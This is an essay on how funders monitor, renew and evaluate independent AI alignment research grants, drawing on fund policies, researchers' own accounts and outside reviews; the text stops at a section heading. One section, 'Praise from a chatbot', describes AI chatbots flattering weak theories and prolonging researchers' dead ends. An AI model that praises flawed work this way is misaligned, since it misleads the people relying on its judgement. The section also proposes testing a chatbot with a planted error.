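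The Long-Term Future Fund published a fictionalised list of grant applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which were which. One applicant asked for $60,000 to continue independent research for six months, studying how language models understand time and how to detect deception. The summary describes the plan, earlier publications on other machine learning subjects, and a volunteering programme that the applicant had expanded from 20 people to more than 150. It does not mention what the research had found so far. The fund's managers may well have known the findings, since they wrote the list for donors and disguised the details. But donors deciding whether to fund such a continuation would want to see the findings too, because they are the evidence that matters most.

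None of these examples gives a success rate. The fund chose the grants in its payout report because they were interesting and showed the range of its work. In the same period, 13 grantees who had received a total of about $530,000 asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

### Monthly reports at the Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project works very differently, paying monthly in arrears against milestone reports. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), monitoring depends on a project's length and value. It typically includes measures of progress that both sides agree on and a monthly call with a research sponsor, an expert AISI assigns to the project. Visits are not mandatory.

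The sponsor first helps the applicant improve the proposal over about three or four weeks. AISI keeps sponsors off the panel that assesses the final application, so that they don't judge a plan they helped write. The same separation would be useful later, when somebody has to decide whether to continue a project that is in trouble. During the project, AISI can also provide an expert for grantees to try out ideas on, which an independent researcher may need more than supervision.

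Someone who knows the field could have told Ruth's project from Jonas's by month six through monthly calls, because Jonas would have had to describe the same obstacle several times. The milestones are probably less informative, because a sensible applicant proposes easy ones when payment depends on reporting against them every month. However, AISI makes payment conditional on submitting the report, and does not state that a missed milestone stops the money. Grantees who believe they will still be paid after missing a milestone have less reason to propose easy ones.

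AISI's rules for unfinished projects may discourage honesty more. A grantee who can't complete the project must tell AISI as soon as possible. A formal review follows, after which the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless the grantee has valid reasons. How harsh this is depends on which reasons count as valid. If Jonas's proof fails because the theorem is false, he has learned something valuable and should be able to stop without penalty. If he can't be sure he won't be penalized, he is safer sending monthly reports until the money runs out. Payment in arrears at least leaves little unearned money to recover.

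When a project ends, the grantee submits a report with findings, deliverables and any required financial and impact assessments. AISI accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI staff then assess whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes. Ruth's failed detector would easily count as an experiment with code. A proof that didn't work would have to be written up as a paper, and private advice to colleagues would be hard to submit.

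The 2026 OpenAI Safety Fellowship has a simpler rule. Fellows should finish with a substantive output. Jonas would fail that test and Ruth would pass. Farid might also pass because of his search tool, unless the funder also asked whether the output answered the original question.

A grantee who needs more money from the Alignment Project has to submit a rationale, a budget and an impact assessment, and AISI doesn't guarantee more funding. Its agreement is with the host institution, so it ends if the researcher moves to another university. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, mostly backed individuals. AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many from the first round are probably still running. AISI's public account of the round gives the amount of funding and the number of projects, but no results that would show whether monthly reporting works.

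### Could a lone researcher apply?

AISI's pages differ on whether independent researchers can apply for funding. The application guidance limits eligibility to researchers based at universities, non-profits and companies, while *How to apply* (2025) also admits an "independent team". The clarification document requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the duration of the funding, which excludes most doctoral students from leading a project. But in answers added after a webinar in August 2025, AISI told independent researchers that they were welcome to apply and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant.

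The webinar answers address the question most directly, and they suggest that an unaffiliated person could apply but would normally need a host to handle the money. It's less clear whether the host also had to employ the person. AISI paid in arrears, but a host with some reserves could pay the researcher each month before the money arrived. The arrangement might suit beginners less well than people who had already done good work in the field, because AISI told career changers that it was less likely to approve applicants who couldn't show they had delivered such work.

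### Instalments, and giving money back

In 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, a donor asked why it didn't pay researchers in three-month instalments. One manager had suggested that money in hand was worth considerably more to the fund than the same sum later. The donor reasoned from this that the fund could support 14 researchers in instalments for every 10 it paid up front, and thought 40% more researchers was a lot to give up.

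Another manager replied that a twelve-month grant was already hard on an independent researcher. With only three months guaranteed, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and a student can't easily enrol for a fraction of a semester. The manager also doubted the 40% figure, because it compared money the fund had with money a donor might give one day.

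If the donor's figure is right, 14 researchers paid in instalments achieve more than 10 paid up front unless the uncertainty reduces each one's output by more than about 29%, or just under four weeks' work in every three months. Someone who has to write an application each quarter and keep a job search going could lose that much, and the loss would be larger if the best people left first. So the manager's objection is at least plausible, though neither side had data.

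Paying grants in instalments also means more decisions. If all 263 grants in the fund's busiest year had lasted twelve months, quarterly renewal would have added 789 decisions to the 878 applications. The fund would have had little evidence for many of them. In the earlier example, three months of silence only lower the chance that a slow project is viable from 0.30 to 0.28.

A funder could promise a full year of funding and pay it quarterly, without deciding each quarter whether to continue. Payments would stop only if the researcher decided to stop. The researcher would have nearly the same security as with a single payment, and the funder would keep the remaining money if the project ended early.

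In the exchange about the 2021 evaluation, a critic of the fund suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the grant. One of the managers thought the fund had done this a few times, but wasn't confident and would have had to check the records. If the fund never counted these cases, it can't know whether the offer changed anyone's behaviour. Mukobi's grant cost less than planned, but only because he graduated early, and it is much easier to return money after a success than after a failure.

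Permission to stop early gives a researcher little reason to do so. Suppose Jonas has a $60,000 stipend for the year, paid up front. If he admits after six months that the proof he is working on is hopeless, he has to return $30,000 and immediately loses his income. If the funder instead lets him keep two months' money while he writes up his five failed attempts and looks for work, he keeps $10,000, the funder gets $20,000 back, and the next person to try the proof can see where those attempts failed. The funder would probably need to require the write-up, since otherwise the offer would also appeal to people who had done nothing.

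### Refused by someone they had never met

JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, which the Long-Term Future Fund had supported and which he later closed. He argues that funders should treat renewals differently from first applications. Someone he knew had received a year's funding, applied for a second year and been refused. Hepburn compares this to a job in which a manager hires you after asking one question by email and never meets you. Almost a year later, a different manager, whom you have also never met, reads your written report and fires you without severance pay. He accepts that this may not be what technically happens, but thinks it describes how a refusal feels.

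His other complaints mostly concern uncertainty. He would rather wait 85 days for a decision promised in 90 than 35 days for one promised in 30, because an applicant can plan around a date that the funder keeps. He lost sleep over when to send another follow-up email to the person who would decide whether he kept his job. He wants funders to set firm decision dates, and to fund a project fully or reject it rather than underfund it and then be disappointed when it goes badly.

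Hepburn acknowledges that his evidence is limited because more people with bad experiences contacted him after he announced that he was closing his organisation. Some had received several grants and then left the field or stopped applying because of how they had been treated during the process. Even a few such cases matter to a fund that follows up on grants only when grantees reapply, because it never reviews the grants of people who don't.

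In the managers' defense, the grants were for a fixed term, and Gleave had said publicly in 2020 that most would not lead to a second one. Bergal admitted that the fund had become unreliable and accepted a fair share of the blame. She put its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 at 29 days, while the mean for all applications to date was 54 days. When Hepburn proposed fixed rounds with a date for every decision, a manager replied that some of the fund's most valuable grants needed an answer very quickly. Evaluation times also varied so much that fixed rounds would make people with easy cases wait and force the fund to reject promising applications it hadn't finished evaluating.

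Gleave's argument for taking risks on unproven people conflicts with Hepburn's complaint. A fund can take a chance on someone no employer would hire because it can let the grant end without firing anyone. But the grantee still loses an income, and Hepburn's point is that the grantee bears that loss alone. If the fund had to treat every refusal to renew as a dismissal, it would become as cautious as employers and make fewer first grants.

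Much of what Hepburn asks for would take little effort, however. If a fifth of 263 grantees sought renewal each year, an hour's conversation with each would take about 53 hours, roughly 2% of the time of the ten part-time managers imagined earlier. The funder could also decide on renewals at least two months before the money ran out. A researcher who knew in October that support would end in December could spend those months writing up their work and applying for jobs.

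A tie-off grant would do the same for a researcher who learns of the refusal at the last minute. Two months on a $60,000 stipend cost $10,000, so six of these payments cost as much as one more year for one person. Neither AISI's guidance for applicants nor EA Funds' announcement of the Transformative AI Fund offers such a payment. The Long-Term Future Fund has described grants that look similar, but they pay for completing successful work. It paid $40,000 for external writers to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn their largely finished research into academic publications, and its list of borderline cases includes $25,000 for a lawyer to finish a book on AI governance that others had funded until then. A tie-off grant for a stalled project would pay for an orderly end, and perhaps for an honest account of what went wrong.

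### Current practice elsewhere

The Transformative AI Fund has promised more openness than its predecessor provided in its busiest years. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports that break grants down by subject, size and assessed impact, with sample explanations of why it made particular grants. It will leave private grants out of its public database but include them in the totals. The first report should appear before the end of 2026, and EA Funds asks readers to judge the fund by these reports and not by its launch announcement. EA Funds also tells donors on the *Transformative AI Fund* page that its full-time team tracks the outcomes of applications, though this can only be a plan so far because the fund opened in August 2026.

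The announcement contains no rule for renewals. EA Funds wants to help people start new things, so a researcher who asks for a third year on the same theorem may find that the fund is interested in their next project but not in finishing the current one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances, relies on recommenders who advise on applications in rounds. Liron Shapira reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that the 2026 round had $20 million to $40 million to give away and six recommenders on its main track, including him. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (TheZvi, 2025) that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every application that looked exciting. Recommenders with that workload have little time left to examine what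 the previous year's grants produced.

Funding rounds can make a rejection easier to accept. An applicant who had won support in one Survival and Flourishing Fund round and lost in a later one could see from the list of funded projects that the money had gone to impressive new work. A researcher who loses a renewal at a fund with rolling applications has no such list, and may compare the refusal with a grant the fund made a year earlier, when it had more money.

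Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announces that the platform has decided its first round of grants. The platform uses a version of the process behind an earlier round, Lightspeed Grants, and that process is expensive to run even without follow-up. For Lightspeed, Habryka's organisation paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time. He estimated that repeating it would cost something like $500,000 a year, about 5% of the roughly $10 million the round distributed. Parikh, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives the new platform's fees as 3% for Lightcone and 2% for evaluators. On a $60,000 grant, the evaluators' fee would be $1,200, which might pay an expert for a day or so. If the expert spends that day choosing the grant, someone else will have to pay for checking progress in month six.

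Researchers outside these funds could answer some of the open questions from public data. Manifund's *Trace* collects public records of AI safety grants and lists their funders and recipients. Counting how often a funder pays the same person twice would give a rough renewal rate, though it would miss private grants and people who moved to another funder. Judging whether those renewals were wise would also require looking at what the work produced.

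## What researchers report about isolation, dead ends and their own progress

Grant records can show who got a second grant but not how a project got stuck. Some researchers have described that themselves, mostly on forums. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts can show funders how projects go wrong but not how often. The writers are also unusual in being willing to describe their disappointments in public. Someone who quietly left the field, or who is still pursuing a dead end without knowing it, has probably written nothing.

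### Four years without a mentor

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (March 2020), a programmer in Kagoshima, Japan, who publishes code as rmoehn, announced that he was giving up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He began as a research student, studying the effects of human interruptions on a system that learns by trial and error. Then he worked part-time while writing software that he hoped would persuade a research organisation to hire him. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, funded nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. In his last year he drew up 23 possible projects, chose one about how a training method handles a supervisor's mistakes, and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. Christiano did not continue the funding, and two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, turned him down.

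He got little feedback. He lived far from other alignment researchers, didn't want to move for family reasons, and missed the best conferences. Research had always left him unsure whether he was doing anything useful, whereas with software, he says, he knows when it works. Yet he published several programs, maintained a calendar of alignment events and organised a writing group, all of which a funder could have counted.

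Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing people early in such careers, asked him what would have helped. He said a patient mentor from 2016 onwards, with a weekly video call. He wanted the mentor to decide how they worked together, because he himself wouldn't have known what structure was good. Linsefors guessed that most people in his position would quit after a few years unless the field gave them better support.

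His explanation of what went wrong kept changing, and he dated the changes. In the original post he mainly blamed a lack of money, contacts and knowledge. Two weeks later he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was probably pursuing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. By December he thought doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, and that programming languages, which already interested him, might have been a better area than machine learning. These explanations partly contradict one another. Most people look back on a failed project only once, and a reader who had seen only one of his explanations would have taken away a much neater lesson.

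### Other ways out

*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a researcher who gave up work on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, two weeks before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 drew worldwide interest to that question. The researcher moved to interpretability, struggled with it and concluded that it was the wrong kind of work, but already had funding to do it. Having a collaborator made the difference, because the researcher could stop trying to contribute to the analysis and instead use engineering skills to speed up the collaborator's research. A grantee working alone would not have had that option. Later, when governments and companies had committed to testing their models, the researcher took a job with the UK government's AI task force.

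A different newcomer got stuck before choosing a project. In *Part 2*, a self-described rant about the research culture of the forum LessWrong, the newcomer recalls picking up the idea that serious researchers should sit down and work out from scratch how to align a superintelligence. The newcomer ended up "doing nothing", or doing work only loosely related to the problem. That changed after the newcomer joined an alignment programme and saw researchers rely heavily on earlier results, run experiments and make small improvements.

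Distance from the field did help one person, who described his experience in a reply to the programmer in Kagoshima. He joined mailing lists about the risks of advanced technology around 1999, decided by about 2005 that he wasn't cut out for alignment research, and eventually became a software engineer. Getting steadily better at that job gave him confidence. In 2017 he noticed that he had something to contribute, and he has since done alignment research as an unpaid hobby in areas that seem neglected to him. He had kept reading the field's discussions, so he was never isolated from its ideas. He had no deadline for results and nobody to tell him if the work was useless, and he admits that its value is hard to judge.

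### Refine

Adam Shimi had been an independent researcher on the $60,000 Long-Term Future Fund grant described earlier. In 2022 he was working at Conjecture, an AI alignment company, where he ran Refine, a three-month programme for people who wanted to develop new theoretical approaches. He explains the reasoning behind Refine in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Newcomers who start alone get almost no feedback, because it comes mainly from other researchers and they don't know any. But those who find a mentor tend to absorb that mentor's view of the problem, which makes it hard to explore a very different one.

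Shimi's solution was to act as a general adviser who criticised every idea without promoting his own agenda. After two weeks of reading and debate, participants would spend ten weeks proposing ideas and discussing them with him. Each discussion was supposed to end with a decision on whether to close the idea. They would close it if it was irrelevant, if it could wait, or if nobody saw a clear way to improve or extend it. The participant would then write something about the closed idea before moving on. Jonas, whose proof failed five times at the same step, never had to decide whether to close his idea.

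Five people took part, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The programme aimed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas, and by that standard Shimi scored it zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still forming an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

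He listed the benefits only after that, rather than opening with them as a substitute for the target. Participants had published about 25 forum posts, met many researchers and become more productive, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

He blamed himself for advertising in the usual places and attracting similar people, each of whom was weak in at least one trait that independent research requires, such as the ability to generate ideas or tolerate the emotional and material difficulties. He also thought the programme should have pushed them earlier to look for holes in existing models of alignment. In the end he doubted the goal of training new researchers too, because it leaves the hard question of what to do about alignment to somebody else. He ran no second cohort and went back to working on that question himself.

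Refine is weak evidence about whether company and criticism help, because it had only five participants and no comparison group. Three months is also very short, since even a viable fast project in the earlier probability example has about a 64% chance of having no results by then. Shimi expected most or all of the participants to contribute something relevant eventually.

He had also arranged for five established researchers to look at some of the participants' output and say whether it excited them. In the retrospective he reports that several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Others gave negative feedback, but he gives the praise extra weight because people in the field are often negative. This may be reasonable, but he doesn't list the individual verdicts, so readers can't weigh them.

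### How a dead end can last

A programmer whose code is wrong usually finds out when it runs, but someone developing a definition or a theory can work for months without a test that would reveal a dead end. Building something is a useful test only if failure would show what to change. In late 2023 and early 2024, the alignment theorist John Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from its failure, so they now consider the project a fairly major mistake.

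A colleague who knew the research question could make up for a missing test, and would probably have asked Jonas about the repeated obstacle by his third attempt. *My first year in AI alignment*, an account of 2022, suggests that many people who try independent research lack this kind of structure or information.

Meanwhile, the researcher stays busy, which feels like progress. In *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, another newcomer found that coding and running experiments took less time than expected, while deciding what to do next took much longer. They wished they had spent less time at the computer and more time thinking with pen and paper. Someone in Jonas's position might instead keep trying new variants of the proof, because that is a more obvious next task than working out whether the step is false.

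The question may then start to change. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, Wentworth imagines a researcher called Carol who reaches the difficult core of a problem, sees nowhere to start, and turns away within seconds. Afterwards she justifies turning away. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier and claim that it can't be solved without it, or say that the easier version will at least make marginal progress. Jonas could do this by restricting his theorem to fewer and fewer training methods until his step holds. His proof would then be correct but apply only to a method nobody uses.

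Solving an easier version first is also a common and often excellent way to do research, and it would have helped the newcomer who got stuck trying to start from nothing. It differs from drift when the researcher can say what the easier version should teach them about the original question and returns to that question afterwards.

Finally, the researcher needs money. Applicants for a renewal have to give reasons to be hopeful, and someone whose rent depends on a proof will more easily see an ambiguous result as a good one. The newcomer on the trial period signed up to deliver food after failing to get a grant. Applications also take time that a researcher might have spent reconsidering the project. The programmer in Kagoshima sometimes spent a week on one job application.

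None of these researchers describes the full sequence in a single project, so it is an inference from several partial accounts. But each part makes the next more likely. Without a test or a knowledgeable colleague, Jonas can judge his progress only by his own sense of effort, and he has to base a convincing application on that.

### When feedback rewards easy problems

Wentworth's main argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* is that the usual kind of feedback encourages researchers to continue work that produces results but doesn't address the important problems. He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob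 works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he continues, even though Wentworth thinks his work solves no problem that matters.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest or foolish. In an invented example, 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and in each funding period 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones produce visible results. If funders renew only the grants with visible results, 5 researchers on hard problems and 30 on easy ones remain after the first period. After the second, about 18 remain on easy problems and probably none on hard ones. Any large gap between the two percentages would have a similar effect. Wentworth points out that selection favours the easy problems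 whether or not they are the right ones to work on.

His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years after the PhD, because he thinks they are more likely to see a way into the hard problems. He also wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He argues for isolating the group from the field's rewards, but doesn't suggest that its members work alone.

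Many readers disagreed. One thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice's problem was hopeless, since the known objections are worst-case arguments and people often give up at the first apparent obstacle. If that reader is right, Alice quit too early, and a funder who admired her honesty would have missed the mistake. Another reader compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language, a position that has become much harder to defend. The same reader recalled that some of the most important papers on language models attracted little attention when they came out. This partly supports Wentworth, who also argued that popular work isn't always the important work, but it also shows how badly experts can misjudge which work is shallow.

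Wentworth replied that every field produces a lot of poor work, and that his complaint was that alignment's most successful work is poor. He made an exception for interpretability, where he thought the incentives were less bad. He said interpretability might plausibly be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

Other readers worried about theory that is never tested, because people reason badly through long abstract arguments if they don't regularly check them against reality. One defended patience by pointing out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Someone replied that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500, and that both received thousands. Nobody in the exchange knew how many of the letters were about science, but neither man was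 cut off from people who could argue with him.

The dispute continued in the comments on *PSA*, a later post whose full title claims that almost nobody is directly working on aligning superintelligence. One commenter complained that people seem to treat any work with today's leading models as disqualifying.

A funder can't settle this argument before deciding on a renewal, but can avoid some of the damage. If Alice writes down why she made no progress, the funder should count that negative result as a reason to back her next project. Bob should have to explain how his results bear on a problem that would still matter if today's models were replaced. A good answer would be a better reason to renew than the results.

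### Whether separate efforts add up

Some alignment theorists doubt that more researchers would speed up the hardest work much. Many people can run experiments in parallel, but some thinking has to happen in order because each step depends on understanding the one before. Two people with private theories can't each do half of the other's work. Ending a slow but sound project therefore does more harm, because a new grantee can't take over three years of someone else's half-formed understanding.

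Conjecture designed Refine around nearly the opposite view, which it drew from Shimi's reading of the history of science. On that reading, answers to difficult questions come from many different approaches, each revealing some of the evidence. The approaches may not be combined until the end.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell had roughly tripled his productivity, which suggests that the right colleague can help a great deal. Even if that figure is their combined output, the pair produces 50% more per stipend than Wentworth did alone. But the estimate is his guess about himself, and it is weak evidence about pairing two strangers.

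### Comparing a plan with the next year's report

Some researchers publish yearly reviews, so an outsider can compare what they planned with what they later say they did. Wentworth's series, *The Plan*, is especially useful because he started it with forecasts. His main subject is natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds in the same environment will arrive at many of the same concepts. In a gas, for example, collisions quickly make each molecule's movement unpredictable, so any observer, human or machine, has to describe the gas by a few quantities such as its total energy. If AI systems form concepts that match human ones for similar reasons, people may be able to find those concepts inside the systems and use them to direct the systems' behavior.

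In the first edition of *The Plan*, at the end of 2021, Wentworth gave the plan a better-than-even chance of working in time. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022. He also expected that within about five years the field would agree on its basic questions and tools, or that he would at least have a workable framework of his own.

A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he acknowledged that the algorithms were late. Attempts to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had basically failed, although a more limited version had worked quite well in an image-generating network. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice somewhat slower. He warned that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about much. He also stopped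 assuming that AI systems should learn human values directly, because he now thought researchers would have to find out which goals such systems can naturally represent.

In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth explains that he isn't really trying to make one particular plan happen and instead works on problems that would get in the way of many different plans. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it makes it harder to check whether he is behind schedule. By the end of 2024, two years before his original forecast ran out, he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its foundations, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

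In his latest review, *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) calls his main mathematical result a major foothold on natural abstraction and says that he and Lorell are looking for the next foothold without knowing what it will look like. He sets no dates, but he lists unsolved problems, such as how to efficiently derive high-level laws like the gas laws from low-level behaviour. A future review could report which of these he has solved.

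Wentworth hasn't drifted, since he has kept to the same question and explained his changes of direction. Whether he is getting closer to an answer is less clear. One reader of the 2025 review thought progress looked slow given how close Wentworth had said he was, though this reader hadn't followed the work in detail since mid-2024. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much as he has to our understanding of concepts, but also thought he was very likely among the ten people who had shown the best understanding of alignment. Readers can use the reviews to check his forecasts, but they need to know the subject to judge the value of his results.

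Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion and hopes to apply the answer to AI, writes similar reviews with looser plans. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), he expected to start 2025 with broader thinking about safe AI and "eventually" return to social instincts. A year later, in *My AGI safety research* (2025), he reported that he had followed this plan. He had sensed diminishing returns from neuroscience, so he spent the year applying what he knew to the alignment problem. He had therefore announced the change of direction in advance and gave a reason for it. But he had set no date for returning to social instincts and named no expected result, so it would have been hard for him to fall short of the plan. He also published a plan for 2023 but no review of that year to compare it with.

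Byrnes found neuroscience easier and more immediately satisfying than his work in 2025, which he compared to wading through mud. Unlike Wentworth's Carol, he chose the harder work. To keep his spirits up, he kept a list of things he thought he knew now that he hadn't known in 2024, and it grew long. A funder could ask any grantee for such a list, with dated entries, because it comes close to the definition of a productive project. Jonas could have filled in the first few months, and would then have seen that he had nothing to add.

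For renewals, a funder could ask the grantee to copy last year's aims unchanged to the top of the report and mark each one as met, missed or dropped, with a reason. This would take about an hour. Like milestones, the aims have to be ones the grantee could visibly miss, as Wentworth did with his algorithms in mid-2022. Readers can learn more about Wentworth's work from that missed forecast than about Byrnes's work from his fulfilled plan.

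### Praise from a chatbot

Independent researchers can now ask an AI chatbot to assess their theories at any hour. A chatbot that can find errors would greatly help someone with no colleagues, but one that praises weak theories could prolong a dead end, because the researcher would seem to have a knowledgeable colleague at last. By 2025, enough people believed they had made a breakthrough with an AI system that LessWrong carried guidance for them. Nobody appears to have measured how many alignment researchers on grants have been misled this way.

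A chatbot's praise for a theory is informative only if it praises weak theories less often. If a chatbot approved of 95% of the theories from viable projects and 90% of those from other projects, its approval would raise the chance that the silent slow project in the earlier example is viable from 0.23 to only 0.24. A hopeful note from the researcher would raise it more. A long conversation could be worse than a single answer, because the researcher may revise the theory until the chatbot approves and then count the approval as a second opinion.

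Mathematicians already get real help from AI, so refusing to use it would be a poor solution. Wentworth expects that if advanced AI arrives soon, people will have to hand over some alignment research to AI systems. He thinks progress will then depend mostly on whether people understand the subject well enough to tell real results from what he calls "slop". A lone researcher who asks a chatbot to assess a theory already has to make that distinction.

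Researchers can test their chatbot in an evening by planting a serious error in a copy of their argument. They then submit the original and the altered copy in separate conversations, presenting both as someone else's work. If the chatbot praises both, its praise of the original is worthless. If it finds the planted error, its criticisms deserve some attention, though a planted error is probably easier to find than one the researcher has overlooked for six months. Jonas could go further and write his proof in a formal language. A proof-checking program would then accept the disputed step only if it followed from what came before.

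## What outside reviewers can and cannot detect

A funder has less reason to doubt an outside reviewer's verdict than a researcher's own report, because the reviewer does not need the next grant. But the reviewer knows far less about the work than the researcher does, and may see only what the researcher has put online.

### What a quick search finds

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere tried to find out in 2021 what had become of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grant, and contacted hardly anyone. He kept the evaluation quick, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. The grants paid for much besides alignment research, including conferences, videos and a community centre in Moscow.

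| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

If success means doing at least as well as expected, the success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six grants with very little information.

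| The six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 65% | 63% |
| Counted as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Counted as successes | 74% | 76% |

Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40%, lower than nearly all of these. He may have divided by all 28 grants, including the five he never judged, which gives 39% by number and 33% by money. Those five were larger than the others, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000.

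At first Sempere took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of the grants, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, illegible or hard to find. He doesn't give a number, so the true success rate could be anywhere in the range.

A funder can allow for this in the earlier probability example. After twelve silent months, a fast project has a 0.07 chance of being viable if silence means there is no result. Suppose instead that a quick search misses a third of existing results. When the search finds nothing, the project's chance of being viable is then 0.16, and some of those projects have already succeeded. An email to the researcher would often settle the matter.

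This kind of search is also poor at detecting drift. In the comments, Sempere said he asked whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. That standard is fair, but it would probably count Farid's search tool as at least a partial success.

Sempere published only two of his individual verdicts. He rated Robert Miles's $39,000 grant for videos more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he added that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers or donors. The other verdict was on the Moscow community centre, which he found hard to judge as a non-Russian. He wrote to the organiser and relied largely on the reply, so this outside evaluation was partly a self-report.

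He kept the rest private because a bad public review could distress people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt the grantee much more than it hurt him. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. One grantee from 2019 replied that he was welcome to publish the review of their grant.

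Privacy made the totals harder to interpret because, as a commenter pointed out, a success rate means little to readers who can't see what the evaluator counted as a failure. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the project and read the private version, said that few of the verdicts would surprise a regular reader of the forums. People who had done valuable work before the grant mostly went on to do more. Sempere also found that most individuals with research grants had done visibly well, while the rest seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he warned that he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed.

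Commenters also disagreed about whether the success rate was too low or too high. Sempere found it disappointing at first, while one reader thought it suggested that the fund was taking too few risks. Under hits-based giving, the table gives little support to either reaction because its categories don't measure the size of a success. As another commenter noted, 99% of the value could have come from a single grant.

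The head of EA Funds welcomed the evaluation and suggested paying $2,000 for any future one that forum readers rated highly, whatever it concluded. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the fund's later years, when it made most of its grants. Other outside evaluations have looked at organisations. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review*, a comparison of groups working on AI risk, focuses on published articles and gives less attention to blog posts and conferences. But it usefully considers whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written the same paper anyway, which Sempere's categories leave out.

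### Expert reviews of one institute

A funder with more time can pay people who know the subject to read the work. The best-documented case in alignment dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was a non-profit that worked mainly on agent foundations, outside mainstream academia. The largest grant Open Philanthropy considered was about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

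MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The funder had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute.

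Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result was still confidential and nobody had written it up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey spent roughly another 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then discussed everything for a day.

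Most reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student", and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. They also doubted that the agenda would do much to reduce AI risk, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are based on deep learning, so the advisers were at least right to consider that scenario.

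Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. The funder's staff were too unsure of their verdict to give nothing, partly because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and helping other researchers into the field, and it wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken.

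### How far the reviewers agreed

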